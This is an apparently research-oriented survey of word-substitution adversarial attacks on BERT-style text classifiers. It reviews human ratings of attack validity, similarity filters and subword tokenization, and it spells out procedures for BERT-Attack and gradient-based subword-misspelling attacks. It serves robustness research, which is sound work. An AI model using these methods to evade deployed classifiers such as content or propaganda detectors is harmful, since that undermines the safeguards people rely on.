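PWWS's ratings fall the most when readers see the context. "Impertinent" can be a synonym for "smart", but not in a sentence about a playful romantic comedy. The two attacks that use a masked language model get the lowest ratings, because the model proposes words that fit the sentence even if they change its meaning. For example, "dog" fits almost anywhere that "cat" does. BAE got the lowest ratings of the four attacks even though it had the strictest sentence-similarity filter.

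The workers were not especially strict. In a trial run, many agreed that replacing "good" with "bad" preserved the meaning, so Hauser and colleagues added a note explaining that two words can fit the same context without meaning the same thing. They also rejected workers who gave strange answers to test pairs such as "sofa" and "couch".

### From one substitution to a whole text

Most attacks change several words in a text, and one bad substitution can spoil it. Hauser and colleagues therefore call a successful attack valid only if every substitution in it is valid. Let q be the share of an attack's substitutions that readers accept, and p(i) the share of its successful texts that contain i substitutions. The estimated share of valid attacks is:

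p(1) × q + p(2) × q² + p(3) × q³ + …

For TextFooler, q is 0.24 in context, so a text with one substitution has a 24% chance of being valid, a text with two has a 5.8% chance, and a text with five has less than a 0.1% chance. If a tenth of the successful texts have one substitution, a fifth have two and the rest have five, the valid share is 0.1 × 0.24 + 0.2 × 0.058 + 0.7 × 0.0008, or about 3.6%.

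Using the actual numbers of substitutions, Hauser and colleagues estimate that readers would accept every change in only about 4% of TextFooler's successful attacks. The share is slightly lower for PWWS, under 2% for BERT-Attack and around 1% for BAE.

The formula assumes that the substitutions in a text are independent, so that accepting one doesn't change the chance of accepting the next. Hauser and colleagues concede that this is false, but they expect the true share to be even lower. One reason is that all the attacks except PWWS favour the most similar sentence at the last step, which makes the last substitution milder than the others. If two substitutions have a 40% and an 8% chance of being valid, their average is 24%, but both are valid in only 3.2% of texts, not the 5.8% calculated from the average. The other reason is that readers probably become less forgiving as the changes add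 up.

The estimate could also be too low, because good substitutions may cluster in texts whose important words happen to have close synonyms. In the extreme case, 24% of TextFooler's successful texts would contain only good substitutions and the rest only bad ones, assuming every text had the same number of changes. Then 24% of the attacks would be valid, however large that number was. The 4% figure therefore assumes no such clustering, which the ratings can't test because the workers judged substitutions and not whole texts. Even in the extreme case, readers would reject a change in about three-quarters of TextFooler's successes and in 87% or more of the successes of each of the other three attacks.

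### Synonyms of the wrong sense

Chiang and Lee looked for the cause in the substitutes. They took 4,140 AG News texts on which PWWS had fooled a BERT classifier by replacing a total of 26,600 words. A program chose each original word's WordNet sense in context, and they checked whether the substitute was a synonym in that sense.

| Type of substitute | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Synonym in the sense the text uses | 5,398 | 20% |
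| Synonym in some other sense | 20,055 | 75% |
| Another form of the same word | about 1,000 | 3.8% |

No human checked this sorting. The program sometimes picks the wrong sense, and WordNet separates some senses so finely that readers might accept a substitute from a neighbouring one. Still, the share of substitutes with the right sense, a fifth, is not far from the 13% that readers accepted in context, even though the two figures come from quite different methods.

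Chiang and Lee also examined lists of 30 candidates for words that TextFooler had replaced. The lists from counter-fitted vectors averaged 0.22 synonyms of the right sense, 1.01 of a wrong sense and 1.55 other forms of the same word. About 27 of the 30 candidates fell into none of these groups. In a headline about rocket builders, TextFooler changed "Second Private Team" to "Second Privy Remit". The candidates for "private" included "soldier" and "confidentiality". BERT's candidates for a masked word contained even fewer synonyms of the right sense, 0.08 per list.

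Chiang and Lee treat the 27 remaining words as mostly invalid. That may be too harsh, since a word can be a usable substitute even if WordNet doesn't list it as a synonym. Fewer than 1% of the words in the counter-fitted lists were synonyms in the right sense, yet readers accepted 24% of TextFooler's substitutions. TextFooler filters its list before choosing a word, which explains some of the difference, but some of the words that WordNet doesn't list as synonyms were probably acceptable too.

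### What a stricter rule does to the success rate

TextFooler rejects candidate substitutes whose counter-fitted vectors are too far from the original word's. Hauser and colleagues added such a rule, with a minimum cosine similarity of 0.5, to the three attacks that had none.

| Attack | AG News, original rules | AG News, minimum 0.5 | Yelp, original rules | Yelp, minimum 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
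| PWWS | 64.95% | 16.38% | 92.23% | 33.26% |
| BERT-Attack | 79.43% | 20.72% | 93.47% | 49.53% |
| BAE | 14.27% | 0.32% | 31.50% | 0.41% |

The version of TextFooler in this test already had the 0.5 minimum, and it succeeded on 84.99% of the news items and 90.47% of the reviews. However, after each substitution, its sentence filter compared the new text with the previous version instead of the original, so the text could drift away from the original. The filter's minimum cosine similarity of 0.878 corresponds to an angle of about 29 degrees between two sentence vectors. Two such steps in the same direction give an angle of about 57 degrees, which is a similarity of 0.54.

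When Hauser and colleagues made the filter compare each version with the original text, TextFooler's success rate fell to 24.95% on AG News and 49.22% on Yelp. Raising the minimum similarity to 0.8 for words and 0.9 for sentences lowered it to 7.51% on AG News and 11.09% on Yelp.

Morris and colleagues had already raised TextFooler's minimum similarity scores until human judges agreed on average that the substitutes kept the meaning, which took 0.9 for words and 0.98 for sentences. They also added a grammar checker. With these changes, TextFooler's success rate against BERT fell from 85.0% to 13.9% on IMDB reviews and from 93.2% to 5.3% on Yelp. The word minimum caused most of the drop, since removing it raised the success rate on Yelp to 74.6%.

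This experiment also shows that the genetic attack had looked weaker than TextFooler against BERT because TextFooler used looser rules. When both followed the same rules on film-review sentences, the genetic search did slightly better, with 95.0% against 91.1% under TextFooler's rules and 12.0% against 10.6% under the strict ones. However, the genetic search needed more than 40 times as many queries.

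The strict rates also differ from the true rates of valid attacks. Hauser and colleagues object that minimums this high discard many substitutions that readers accepted. Chiang and Lee found that such minimums also let bad substitutions through. The two researchers tested how well word similarity separates right-sense synonyms from other substitutes, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. It scored 0.980 against antonyms but only 0.627 against synonyms of the wrong sense. It scored 0.433, worse than guessing, against other forms of the same word, because a form such as "marketed" is closer to "market" than most real synonyms are.

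A high minimum therefore favours changes to word endings, which usually break the grammar. The grammar checker is meant to catch these errors, but when Chiang and Lee put an average of 4.37 verbs per text into the wrong form, it reported an average of only 0.97 errors per text.

### Why the BERT-Attack raters were kinder

Li and colleagues had judged their own attack much more favourably. Three judges read 100 original and 100 altered texts from each of two datasets in shuffled order. They labelled each text and scored its meaning and grammar, with 5 being the best.

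| Texts | Correct label | Meaning | Grammar |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, original | 91% | 4.1 | 3.9 |
| IMDB, altered | 85% | 3.9 | 3.7 |
| Inference pairs, original | 90% | 3.9 | 4.0 |
| Inference pairs, altered | 70% | 3.7 | 3.6 |

The judges did almost as well with the altered film reviews as with the originals, and with 100 texts in each group, a six-point gap could be due to chance. But the crowd workers in the later study accepted only 7% of BERT-Attack's substitutions in context.

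The two groups answered different questions. The judges probably rated how much sense each text made by itself. Their meaning score cannot measure how much of the original survived, because the originals were scored too and got well under 5. The crowd workers saw the old and new wording together and judged whether the change preserved the meaning. Even in a direct comparison, people can be too lenient if the question is vague. Morris and colleagues argue that people will call two texts "similar" because they differ in only a few words, even when those words change what the text says.

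The amount of text also matters. The IMDB reviews average 215 words, and BERT-Attack changed 4.4% of them, or about nine words. Someone reading a full review of that length still has about 206 unchanged words to help them judge whether the reviewer liked the film. A crowd worker shown a short fragment with a highlighted word has little else to judge. The sentences in the inference pairs are only about 10 to 20 words long, and the judges' accuracy on those pairs fell by 20 points.

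Both assessments of BERT-Attack can be correct, because most of its substitutions changed the meaning of a phrase but most of the film reviews kept their label. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the candidate substitutes are sometimes antonyms or unrelated words.

### Later checks by readers

Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, asked 378 people both questions, using nine attacks and reviews of at most 50 words. The participants first labelled altered and original reviews without seeing them side by side. They gave the right label to 88.8% of the originals and 71.9% of the altered texts. They then compared other altered reviews with their originals and rated how well the meaning was preserved, as 1 ("no"), 2 ("somehow"), 3 ("almost") or 4 ("yes"). The table covers five of the nine attacks, including an older greedy attack known as Kuleshov.

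| Attack | Right label | Meaning preserved (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Kuleshov | 86.8% | 2.09 |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 2.47 |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 2.09 |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% | 2.07 |
| BAE | 55.4% | 1.7 |

The Kuleshov and PWWS attacks have the same score for preserving meaning, but readers identified the original label 12 percentage points more often after Kuleshov. Readers gave TextFooler's altered reviews the original label nearly as often as they did unaltered reviews, although they rated the meaning between "somehow" and "almost" preserved. For reviews altered by BAE, readers identified the original label only slightly more often than chance.

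The success rate depends heavily on the criterion for a valid attack. TextFooler flipped 90.47% of BERT's correct answers on short Yelp reviews. If 85.9% of the altered texts keep their label, the corrected rate is about 78%. If every substitution must keep the meaning and only 4% of the texts meet that standard, the rate is under 4%. These estimates are rough because they combine different samples and slightly different classifiers, but no plausible correction for those differences would close the gap.

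A much smaller share of examples kept their original label in *Adversarial GLUE* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark built with 14 attack methods. At least four of five annotators chose the original label for only about 10% of the generated examples. The strict voting rule doesn't explain this result alone. If each annotator independently had a 72% chance of choosing the original label, about 57% of the examples would pass. The benchmark also includes inference and question-matching tasks, and attacks that rewrite whole sentences, so the 10% doesn't measure word substitution in reviews specifically.

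Human attackers also have trouble preserving a text's true label. *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021) compared substitutions made by people with those made by algorithms, and the human ones preserved a review's sentiment less well.

An easier check is to train a classifier on altered texts with their old labels and see whether its accuracy on ordinary texts falls. *Towards Variable-Length Textual Adversarial Attacks* (2021), whose attack does more than swap words, reports changes in accuracy of only −0.4 to +0.8 and concludes that most labels were still correct. The test is not very sensitive, however. When Hauser and colleagues added 179,335 TextFooler texts to their Yelp training data, accuracy on ordinary reviews fell only from 97.31% to 96.65%, although by their own estimate nearly all such texts contain a change that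 readers reject.

Officially, an attack must still preserve the text's meaning. *From Insight to Exploit* (2025), which attacks large language models prompted to classify text, counts an altered sentence as adversarial only if it keeps its original meaning.

However, researchers often use automatic scores instead of human readers. *OpenFact at CheckThat! 2024* (Lewoniewski, Stolarski and colleagues, 2024) describes an entry to a competition that used such scores. The competition gave a text zero if its label did not flip. Otherwise, it multiplied a program's estimate of similarity in meaning by a measure of how many characters had stayed the same. The team doubled BERT-Attack's candidates from 36 to 72 per word and allowed less likely ones. Against BERT on propaganda detection, the success rate rose from 69% to 80%, while the meaning score fell only from 0.68 to 0.67. The score alone can't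 show whether the extra substitutes were nearly as good as the first ones or the program failed to detect the difference.

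## What does a whole-word dictionary miss in a model that reads subwords?

An attack can only use the substitutes in its source, and most substitution dictionaries contain whole words, while a BERT classifier processes subwords. Some words have no dictionary entry, so the attack cannot replace them. For words that do have an entry, the dictionary doesn't show how the classifier's tokenizer will split each candidate. Changing one subword can also produce a string that is in no dictionary, so an attack limited to dictionary entries cannot use it.

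### The three gaps in one small vocabulary

Suppose a classifier's tokenizer works like BERT's WordPiece and always takes the longest piece that fits. Its vocabulary contains the words `by`, `comic`, `funny`, `heist` and `review`, the word beginnings `re` and `un`, and the continuing pieces `##watch`, `##view`, `##see`, `##able` and `##ible`. It also contains every letter as both a word beginning and a continuing piece. The text to attack is "a rewatchable comic heist by lindqvist".

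| Word | Tokens | Thesaurus candidates |
|---|---|---|
| a | a | none |
| rewatchable | re + watch + able | none |
| comic | comic | funny, comical, risible |
| heist | heist | robbery, burglary |
| by | by | none |
| lindqvist | nine single letters | none |

The classifier receives 16 tokens. A thesaurus attack can change two of them, "comic" and "heist". Twelve of the others belong to a new compound and a surname, neither of which is in the thesaurus. A real vocabulary would split the surname into fewer pieces, so this toy vocabulary exaggerates the proportion of tokens the attack can't change.

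A thesaurus lists "funny," "comical" and "risible" as synonyms for "comic," but the classifier's tokenizer splits them differently. "Funny" is one token, as "comic" is. "Comical" becomes comic + a + l, which keeps the original token and adds two single-letter tokens. "Risible" becomes r + i + s + ible, which replaces one token with four.

An attacker who edits subword pieces can also change "rewatchable" into words that no thesaurus would list. Replacing "watch" with "see" gives "reseeable", which most readers could work out. Replacing "able" with "ible" gives "rewatchible", a misspelling that many would overlook.

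Editing a subword can also produce an ordinary word. Roth and colleagues treat subword edits as a separate category between character edits and word edits, but their example changes "fantastic" to "fantastical", which a dictionary could also supply.

### Words without an entry

*Efficient Combinatorial Optimization for Word-level Adversarial Textual Attack* (2021) writes Bᵢ for the set of substitutes for word i and notes that this set can be empty. The attack may keep each word or choose one of its substitutes, so the number of texts within its reach, counting the original, is

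(1 + |B₁|) × (1 + |B₂|) × … × (1 + |Bₙ|)

where |Bᵢ| is the number of substitutes. The toy review has three substitutes for "comic" and two for "heist", which gives 4 × 3 = 12 texts. Each word without an entry multiplies the total by one. If the classifier calls the review positive mainly because of "rewatchable", all 11 altered versions leave its main evidence in place, and no search method can do anything about that.

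The problem also affects common words. Zang and colleagues give the example of a film-review sentence about a broken pie dish. WordNet has no synonym for "pie". The genetic attack, which uses word vectors and a language model, produced six substitutes, including "tart", "cake" and "shoemaker". HowNet, which matches words by their minimal units of meaning, produced 63, including "cake", "pizza" and "cheese".

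Inflected forms are easier to handle. Zang and colleagues reduce each word to its dictionary form, look that up, and then inflect the substitutes to fit the sentence. For example, "watched" leads to "watch", then "view", then "viewed". This works as long as the software recognises the form, but it doesn't help with a new compound whose base form is also missing from the dictionary. The gap is probably wider in languages that form compounds freely, such as German.

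Most names have no synonyms, so an empty set of substitutes is often correct for a name such as "lindqvist". PWWS can replace a name with one that is common in texts of another class, but this changes which person or place the text is about. An attack that must preserve meaning therefore misses no valid substitution when it leaves such a name unchanged.

### How BERT-Attack replaces a word of several pieces

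BERT-Attack uses a masked language model to propose candidate replacements. Like the classifier, this model reads subwords, so the attack needs a special procedure for words that the tokenizer splits.

The attack gives the language model the whole text with nothing masked, and the model returns the K most probable tokens for every position. Li and colleagues leave the words visible because if they masked a word, the model could use only the context to propose substitutes. They would also have to run the model again for each word they attacked, whereas one pass over the visible text covers every position.

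When the chosen word is a single token, its K proposals are the candidates. The attack removes stop words and, in sentiment tasks, antonyms. A word of t pieces takes more work:

1. Take the K proposals for each of the t pieces.
2. Form every combination with one proposal from each position. There are Kᵗ of them.
3. Join each combination into a string.
4. Compute the perplexity of each combination with the language model and keep the K combinations with the lowest values.
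5. Filter these and try them on the classifier, as with any other candidates.

Perplexity measures how improbable a language model finds a sequence. For t pieces with probabilities p₁ to pₜ, the usual formula is

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₜ)^(−1/t)

A combination of two pieces with probabilities 0.5 and 0.02 has a perplexity of 10. One with probabilities 0.1 and 0.2 has a perplexity of about 7, so it ranks higher even though its first piece is less likely.

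With K = 48, a word of two pieces has 2,304 combinations, a word of three has 110,592 and a word of four has more than 5.3 million. The attack keeps only 48 of them, so a long word requires no more classifier queries than a short one, though it does require more computation by the attacker's own language model.

Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues object in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (2021) that the search can grow exponentially for rare or composite words. Li and colleagues' running times suggest this seldom mattered in film reviews. The attack took 16.0 seconds per IMDB review with the subword procedure and 14.2 seconds without it. Most of the attacked words in those reviews were probably only one or two tokens long.

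In the toy vocabulary, with K = 2, the model might propose "re" and "un" for the first piece of "rewatchable", "watch" and "view" for the second, and "able" and "ible" for the third. The eight resulting strings include "rewatchable" itself, along with "rewatchible", "reviewable" and "unwatchable". A language model may well rank "unwatchable" as the most natural of the new strings, although it turns praise into a complaint. The attack uses a list of antonyms to prevent this, but the list might lack "unwatchable" for the same reason that the thesaurus lacks "rewatchable".

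Unlike a dictionary, the procedure must also replace a word's pieces with the same number of pieces, so a one-token word can only become another single entry in the vocabulary. In the toy example, BERT-Attack could replace "comic" with "funny" but not with "risible", which a thesaurus attack would try.

Li and colleagues describe BERT's tokenizer as BPE, but BERT uses WordPiece. The error doesn't affect the procedure, which works with any tokenizer whose pieces join to form words.

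### What the subword procedure adds

Li and colleagues measured the procedure's contribution by running BERT-Attack with a rule that skipped every word split into more than one piece. They tested this version on the Yelp reviews and on MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs for natural language inference. The MNLI figures match their attack on the premise, the first sentence of each pair.

| Texts | Multi-piece words | Attacked accuracy | Words changed | Sentence similarity |
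|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | attacked | 5.1% | 4.1% | 0.77 |
| Yelp | skipped | 7.1% | 4.3% | 0.74 |
| MNLI | attacked | 11.9% | 7.9% | 0.68 |
| MNLI | skipped | 14.7% | 9.3% | 0.63 |

Skipping these words protected about 20 more texts in every 1,000 from the attack on Yelp and 28 on MNLI. The attack's success rate fell from 94.7% to 92.6% on Yelp and from 86.0% to 82.7% on MNLI. With test samples of about 1,000 texts, chance could explain part of either difference, but all three measures moved the same way on both tasks. When the attack could not change the most useful word, it presumably had to change more of the others, which would also explain the lower similarity.

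The difference does not measure how much a dictionary attack loses, because the restricted version of BERT-Attack skipped every word that the tokenizer splits, while a dictionary attack skips only words without an entry, however many pieces they have. For example, the restricted BERT-Attack would skip "risible", which has four pieces, but a thesaurus attack could replace it with "funny". If "pie" were a single token, either version of BERT-Attack could replace it, but an attack using WordNet could not.

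The experiment therefore measures how much an attack gains from being able to replace split words when it already has K proposals for every other word. Many split words have dictionary entries, so replacing only the ones without entries might lower accuracy by less than two or three points. But a dictionary attack also has far fewer candidates for the remaining words, so each word it can't replace could weaken it more. A direct test would give a dictionary attack extra candidates only for the words its dictionary lacks.

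### Changing one piece of a word

Some attacks edit the classifier's tokens directly, so they can produce strings that aren't in any dictionary. They usually need a full copy of a model because they use gradients to choose the new token.

A gradient describes the effect of small changes, but no small change turns one token into another. Guo and colleagues therefore give every vocabulary entry a weight at each position. They feed the model the weighted average of the entries' vectors and use the gradient to adjust the weights. After 100 rounds, they draw complete texts from the weights until one fools the classifier. Accuracy on news items fell from 95.1% to 2.5% for BERT and from 94.8% to 6.6% for GPT-2, a 2019 language model they had trained as a classifier.

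The attack by Guo and colleagues treats a piece of a word like a whole word. To keep the pieces together, it penalizes text that is improbable under a language model. When they removed this penalty, the attack changed "accession talks" in a news item about Turkey and the European Union to "accessrage negotiations", apparently by keeping "access" and replacing the ending. With the penalty, it changed whole words instead, and the talks were now with "Barcelona". The classifier moved both versions from world news to business. Penalizing improbable text therefore makes this kind of attack less likely to produce strings that no dictionary lists, and more likely to substitute ordinary words that can change the facts.

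Liu, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *Character-level White-Box Adversarial Attacks against Transformers via Attachable Subwords Substitution*, set out to produce such strings. They wanted to make spelling mistakes with the help of gradients, but a model that reads tokens has no gradients for individual characters. Replacing a piece in the middle of a word has the same effect as replacing its characters. The attack works as follows:

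1. Rank the words by gradient, averaging over the pieces of each word.
2. Cut each selected word into at least three pieces. The first is the longest vocabulary entry that fits in the first half of the word, and the last is the longest that fits in the second half. The ordinary tokenizer cuts whatever lies between.
3. Keep the outer pieces and use weights, as Guo and colleagues do, to find replacements for the middle.
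4. Join the pieces and test the text on the classifier. If the label has not changed, add more words, up to 15 per text.

The second step accounts for how a misspelling changes the tokens. BERT's tokenizer keeps "boston" whole but splits "bosfon" into "bo", "sf" and "on". An attack that started from the single token "boston" would have no middle piece to replace.

Two penalties keep the new piece close to the old one. One compares their lengths, and the other compares their appearance, using an image-recognition network that has processed a picture of every piece set in Helvetica. In one Yelp review, the attack changed BERT's label from positive to negative by changing "rock" to "robk", "rings" to "riigs", "baby" to "bacy" and "stating" to "staging".

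An attacker has far more subword pieces to choose from than synonyms. Liu and colleagues count 438 two-letter pieces that continue a word in the vocabulary, 1,438 three-letter pieces and 1,573 four-letter pieces. In tests by Zang and colleagues, WordNet gives an average of three or four substitutes per word. Most pieces would turn any given word into nonsense, but this attack needs only one that looks right.

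The attack reduced BERT's accuracy from 95.1% to 3.2% on news items and from 97.3% to 4.0% on Yelp reviews, with six or seven queries per text. Much of this drop depended on the gradients. When the attack picked its words at random, BERT's accuracy on the news items fell only to 54.2%. The results are therefore weak evidence of how well an attacker would do with access only to class scores, who would have to find a useful piece by trial and error.

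Readers also notice these changes. Three judges labelled 90.3% of the original news items correctly and 80.8% of the altered ones. They spotted 93.4% of the changed words and could restore 82.4%. A typical reader would understand the text but notice that something was wrong, which a synonym attack is supposed to prevent.

### When the tokenizer cuts the edited text again

An attack that edits tokens has to join them into text before submitting them to an ordinary classifier. The classifier's tokenizer then splits that text into its canonical tokens, which may differ from the ones the attack produced. This second split is called re-tokenization.

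In the toy vocabulary, an attacker could replace "watch" with "view" in re + watch + able, expecting the classifier to receive re + view + able. But the joined string is "reviewable", and the tokenizer, which takes the longest piece that fits, splits it into review + able. The classifier receives two tokens instead of three, and its output may differ from the one the attacker computed. The substitution also changes the meaning for a human reader, who will take "reviewable" to mean "open to review".

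Guo and colleagues report that their attack once chose the subwords jui + cy, but the tokenizer split the resulting word into juic + y. Such differences affected about 2% of tokens. The texts generally still fooled the classifier, and the reported accuracies already include the effect because Guo and colleagues measured them after re-tokenization. They suggest that an attacker could avoid the problem by drawing texts until the tokenizer returns the same subwords the attack chose.

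Liu and colleagues saw this much more often, with the tokenizer splitting 31.2% of their words differently than the attack intended. For example, the attack built a word from bo + sl + on, but the tokenizer split it into bos + lon. These different splits caused only 3% of attacks to fail, which was 35% of all failures. In the other 65%, the search had not found good enough replacements.

The rates of 2% and 31.2% are not directly comparable, since one counts tokens and the other counts words. Still, one would expect the two methods to give very different rates. Guo and colleagues start from the canonical cut and favour fluent text, so most of their tokens remain ordinary words. Liu and colleagues start from a cut the tokenizer would not have made, and then misspell the word.

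Their rule of keeping the outer pieces long is meant to limit the damage, because a long piece is less likely to join with a neighbouring letter to form a new token. Of the 676 possible two-letter strings, 65% are continuing pieces in the vocabulary, so adding a letter to a single-letter piece will often form another entry. Only about 8% of three-letter strings and 0.3% of four-letter strings are entries.

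It is less clear why so many attacks still work when the misspelled word is split differently. One likely reason is that the classifier had learned to use the correctly spelled word as a token, and no split of the misspelling produces that token. For example, "Boslon" does not yield "boston" whether it is split into two pieces or three.

An attack can also check how its text will be tokenized while it is still searching. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, looked for short sequences that push a model towards a chosen output when added to any input. When they attacked GPT-2 as a text generator, they converted the sequence to text and retokenized it after each replacement. They found that retokenizing rarely disrupted the search when sequences had only three to six subwords.

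A dictionary attack never has this problem because it submits an edited string, so the classifier's score already reflects that string's canonical tokenization.

### What the gaps cost a dictionary attack

An attacker who can see the model's scores doesn't need to know how the tokenizer works, because they can measure how each substitution changes those scores. This is the main argument against overstating the mismatch between a whole-word dictionary and a subword model.

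Suppose the toy classifier gives the review a 95% probability of being positive with "funny", 94% with "comical" and 60% with "risible". The attack keeps "risible" without recording that four tokens replaced one. The low score might come from the splitting, or "risible" might have appeared mostly in scornful reviews in the training data. The attack benefits either way, so it doesn't need the token count. Without token information in the dictionary, the attack spends some queries on harmless candidates, but it still finds the harmful one.

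This argument holds only for candidates that reach the classifier, and many attacks, including TextFooler and the genetic attack, shorten the list first. Zang and colleagues removed out-of-vocabulary words from their lists of substitutes. That rule makes sense for a whole-word model, but BERT could have processed those words as subwords. The rule probably removed some of the candidates that BERT's tokenizer would have split into the most pieces, before the attack could test their effect on the score.

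Querying the model does not help with missing entries either, because there is no candidate to submit. The closest measurement of their effect comes from the same tests, in which Zang and colleagues ran the same particle swarm search against BERT with two sources of candidates. They attacked 1,000 texts from each of three datasets. In SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs for inference, the attack changed only the second sentence of each pair.

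| Texts | Substitutes per word, WordNet | Substitutes per word, HowNet | Success rate, WordNet | Success rate, HowNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB reviews | 3.55 | 13.92 | 96.2% | 98.7% |
| SST-2 sentences | 3.08 | 10.97 | 80.9% | 91.2% |
| SNLI pairs | 3.14 | 12.87 | 62.6% | 78.9% |

Giving the attack roughly four times as many substitutes added only 2.5 points on film reviews, where it already had little room to improve, but 10.3 points on single sentences and 16.3 on inference pairs. A long review usually contains several words that the classifier relies on, so if the attack can't replace one, it can try another. A sentence of eight or ten words may contain only one such word, and Zang and colleagues also rejected any text in which more than a quarter of the words had changed.

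A better search can make up for a short list of substitutes, at least in long texts. On IMDB, the swarm search with WordNet, the smaller source, had a higher success rate than the greedy search with HowNet, which reached 80.5%. The greedy search with WordNet reached 73.0%. On SNLI, the greedy search with HowNet did better, at 66.3% compared with 62.6% for the swarm search with WordNet.

These gains probably overstate the effect of missing entries. HowNet offers substitutes for words that WordNet lacks, but it also offers more substitutes for words that WordNet covers, and the success rates combine the two effects. Some of the additional substitutes are doubtful, like "cheese" for "pie". But in a check on SST-2 sentences, human judges gave the original label to 72.0% of the successful texts from HowNet and the swarm search, and to 66.5% of those from WordNet and the greedy search. The difference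 was not statistically significant, and there is no sign that HowNet's substitutes changed the correct label more often.

All of this assumes that the attacker can see scores and make hundreds of queries. An attacker limited to 20 queries would benefit from knowing in advance which candidates the tokenizer will break up, provided that such candidates do more harm. Anyone with a copy of the tokenizer could sort a thesaurus list by number of pieces without querying the classifier. The sorted list would be even more useful to an attacker who sees only labels and so cannot compare substitutes by score.

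## Does cutting a word into more pieces make a classifier easier to fool?

Sorting candidate substitutes by their number of pieces helps an attacker only if words that are split harm the classifier more than other words do. Attack results can't easily show whether this is true, because a substitute with more pieces than the original word usually differs from it in other ways too.

### Three differences in one swap

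The toy thesaurus has three substitutes for "comic" in "a rewatchable comic heist by lindqvist".

| Substitute | Meaning compared with "comic" | Frequency in English | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| funny | close | high | 1 |
| comical | close | low | 3 |
| risible | often scornful | very low | 4 |

The toy classifier was less confident that the review was positive with "risible" than with "funny", possibly because of the word's meaning. Critics mostly call a film risible to mock it, and a human reader might hesitate too. The cause could also be the word's frequency, since if "risible" occurred in only five training reviews and four were hostile, the classifier would have learned to associate it with negative reviews. Or the cause could be the splitting, because `r`, `i`, `s` and `ible` occur in many unrelated words, and the model has to infer the meaning from their combination.

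The effect of splitting a word is especially hard to separate from the effect of its rarity. Tokenizers build their vocabularies from word counts, so the words they split are mostly rare, and comparing split substitutes with whole ones largely compares rare words with common ones. A fairer test would compare words just frequent enough to get their own vocabulary entry with words that narrowly missed the cutoff.

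One translation system by Sennrich, Haddow and Birch kept the 500,000 most frequent words whole, which allows a rough version of this comparison. It translated the split words just past the cutoff better than the whole words just before it, although the two groups were almost equally frequent. Translation with an older network differs greatly from sentiment classification with BERT, but the result is a reason not to assume that splitting causes the harm. A model may have learned the pieces of a rare word much better than the whole word.

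None of the attack results described above are grouped by the number of tokens in the original word or its substitute, so they don't directly measure how success depends on the number of pieces a word is split into. The closest evidence is the test of BERT-Attack without split words, but it didn't show whether splitting makes a word easier to attack.

Unknown tokens don't explain the success of word-substitution attacks. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues, 2024) measured the share of attacked texts that contained BERT's "unknown" token. The share was zero on all five datasets for TextFooler, BERT-Attack and BAE, and ranged from 17% to 50% for TextBugger, which also alters characters. When a word-substitution attack inserts a rare word, BERT therefore receives it as pieces that are in its vocabulary.

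### The same string, cut two ways

A cleaner test keeps the string and changes only the cut. Let c(X) be the canonical tokenization of a text X, and c′(X) a non-canonical one. Let p_y be the probability that the model gives the correct class when it receives those tokens. Then

effect of a swap = p_y(c(X)) − p_y(c(X′))

effect of cutting = p_y(c(X)) − p_y(c′(X))

The effect of cutting is the change in the classifier's probability when the same text is split into different tokens, such as "comic" as a single token and as c + o + m + i + c. The word's meaning and frequency are the same in both inputs, so any change comes from the tokens.

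This test can split a word into more pieces, but it can't always split one into fewer. The toy classifier can't read "risible" as one token, because its vocabulary has no such entry. The test can therefore show whether splitting "comic" into five pieces does harm, but not whether "risible" would be harmless as one token.

Unlike a synonym attack, the test also gives the classifier a sequence of pieces it has never seen. The tokenizer cut "risible" into r + i + s + ible wherever it occurred in the training text, so the classifier has seen that sequence, even if rarely, but it has never seen "comic" as five letters. Any loss of accuracy in the test therefore reflects both finer cutting and unfamiliar cutting, so the test probably overstates how much fragmentation contributes to a synonym attack.

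### Typing errors in BERT

In 2020, Sun and colleagues found early evidence that BERT is sensitive to broken words by adding typos to film-review sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST). They used gradients to rank the words by influence. The table shows BERT's accuracy with up to ten typos per sentence.

| Typos per sentence | In the most influential words | In random words | In the least influential words |
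|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.9% | 92.9% | 92.9% |
| 1 | 69.0% | 86.1% | 91.7% |
| 5 | 53.6% | 60.8% | 87.2% |
| 10 | 53.0% | 39.3% | 83.9% |

The paper also reports 70.3% for one typo in the most influential word, and the 22.6-point loss it reports matches 70.3% rather than 69.0%. The difference is too small to matter here.

A typo changes both a word's spelling and how the tokenizer splits it. Sun and colleagues suggested that BERT is so sensitive to typos because of the changed split, as with "inspird" (ins + pi + rd). But BERT would lose the token it had learned for "inspire" even if the tokenizer kept the misspelling as one piece.

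The choice of typo matters too. The published procedure tries the possible typos of a word against the classifier and stops if one flips the label. With ten typos in random words, accuracy dropped to 39.3%, well below the 50% or so expected from guessing between two classes. Losing information could lower accuracy to the level of guessing, but the further drop suggests that the procedure found typos that pushed the classifier towards the wrong answer.

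Of the kinds of typo tested, inserting a character hurt BERT least, which Sun and colleagues attribute to how little an insertion often changes the tokens. Their example, "robustnesss", becomes three tokens (robust + ness + s), as many as "inspird", but keeps both tokens of the correctly spelled word. The number of pieces may therefore matter less than whether the informative ones remain.

Sun and colleagues also tested the typos on two older networks that don't split words into subwords. One used GloVe vectors for whole words, and the other added information about characters.

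| Typos per sentence | BERT | GloVe | GloVe with characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.9% | 85.4% | 85.7% |
| 1 | 70.3% | 79.0% | 79.8% |
| 5 | 53.6% | 75.8% | 76.4% |

The GloVe network lost 6.4 points from one typo, so losing a word does some damage even without subwords. BERT lost 22.6 points, and some of the difference could come from misleading pieces. However, the typos were chosen to fool BERT. A fair comparison would also need typos chosen to fool the GloVe networks, and those would probably have hurt them more.

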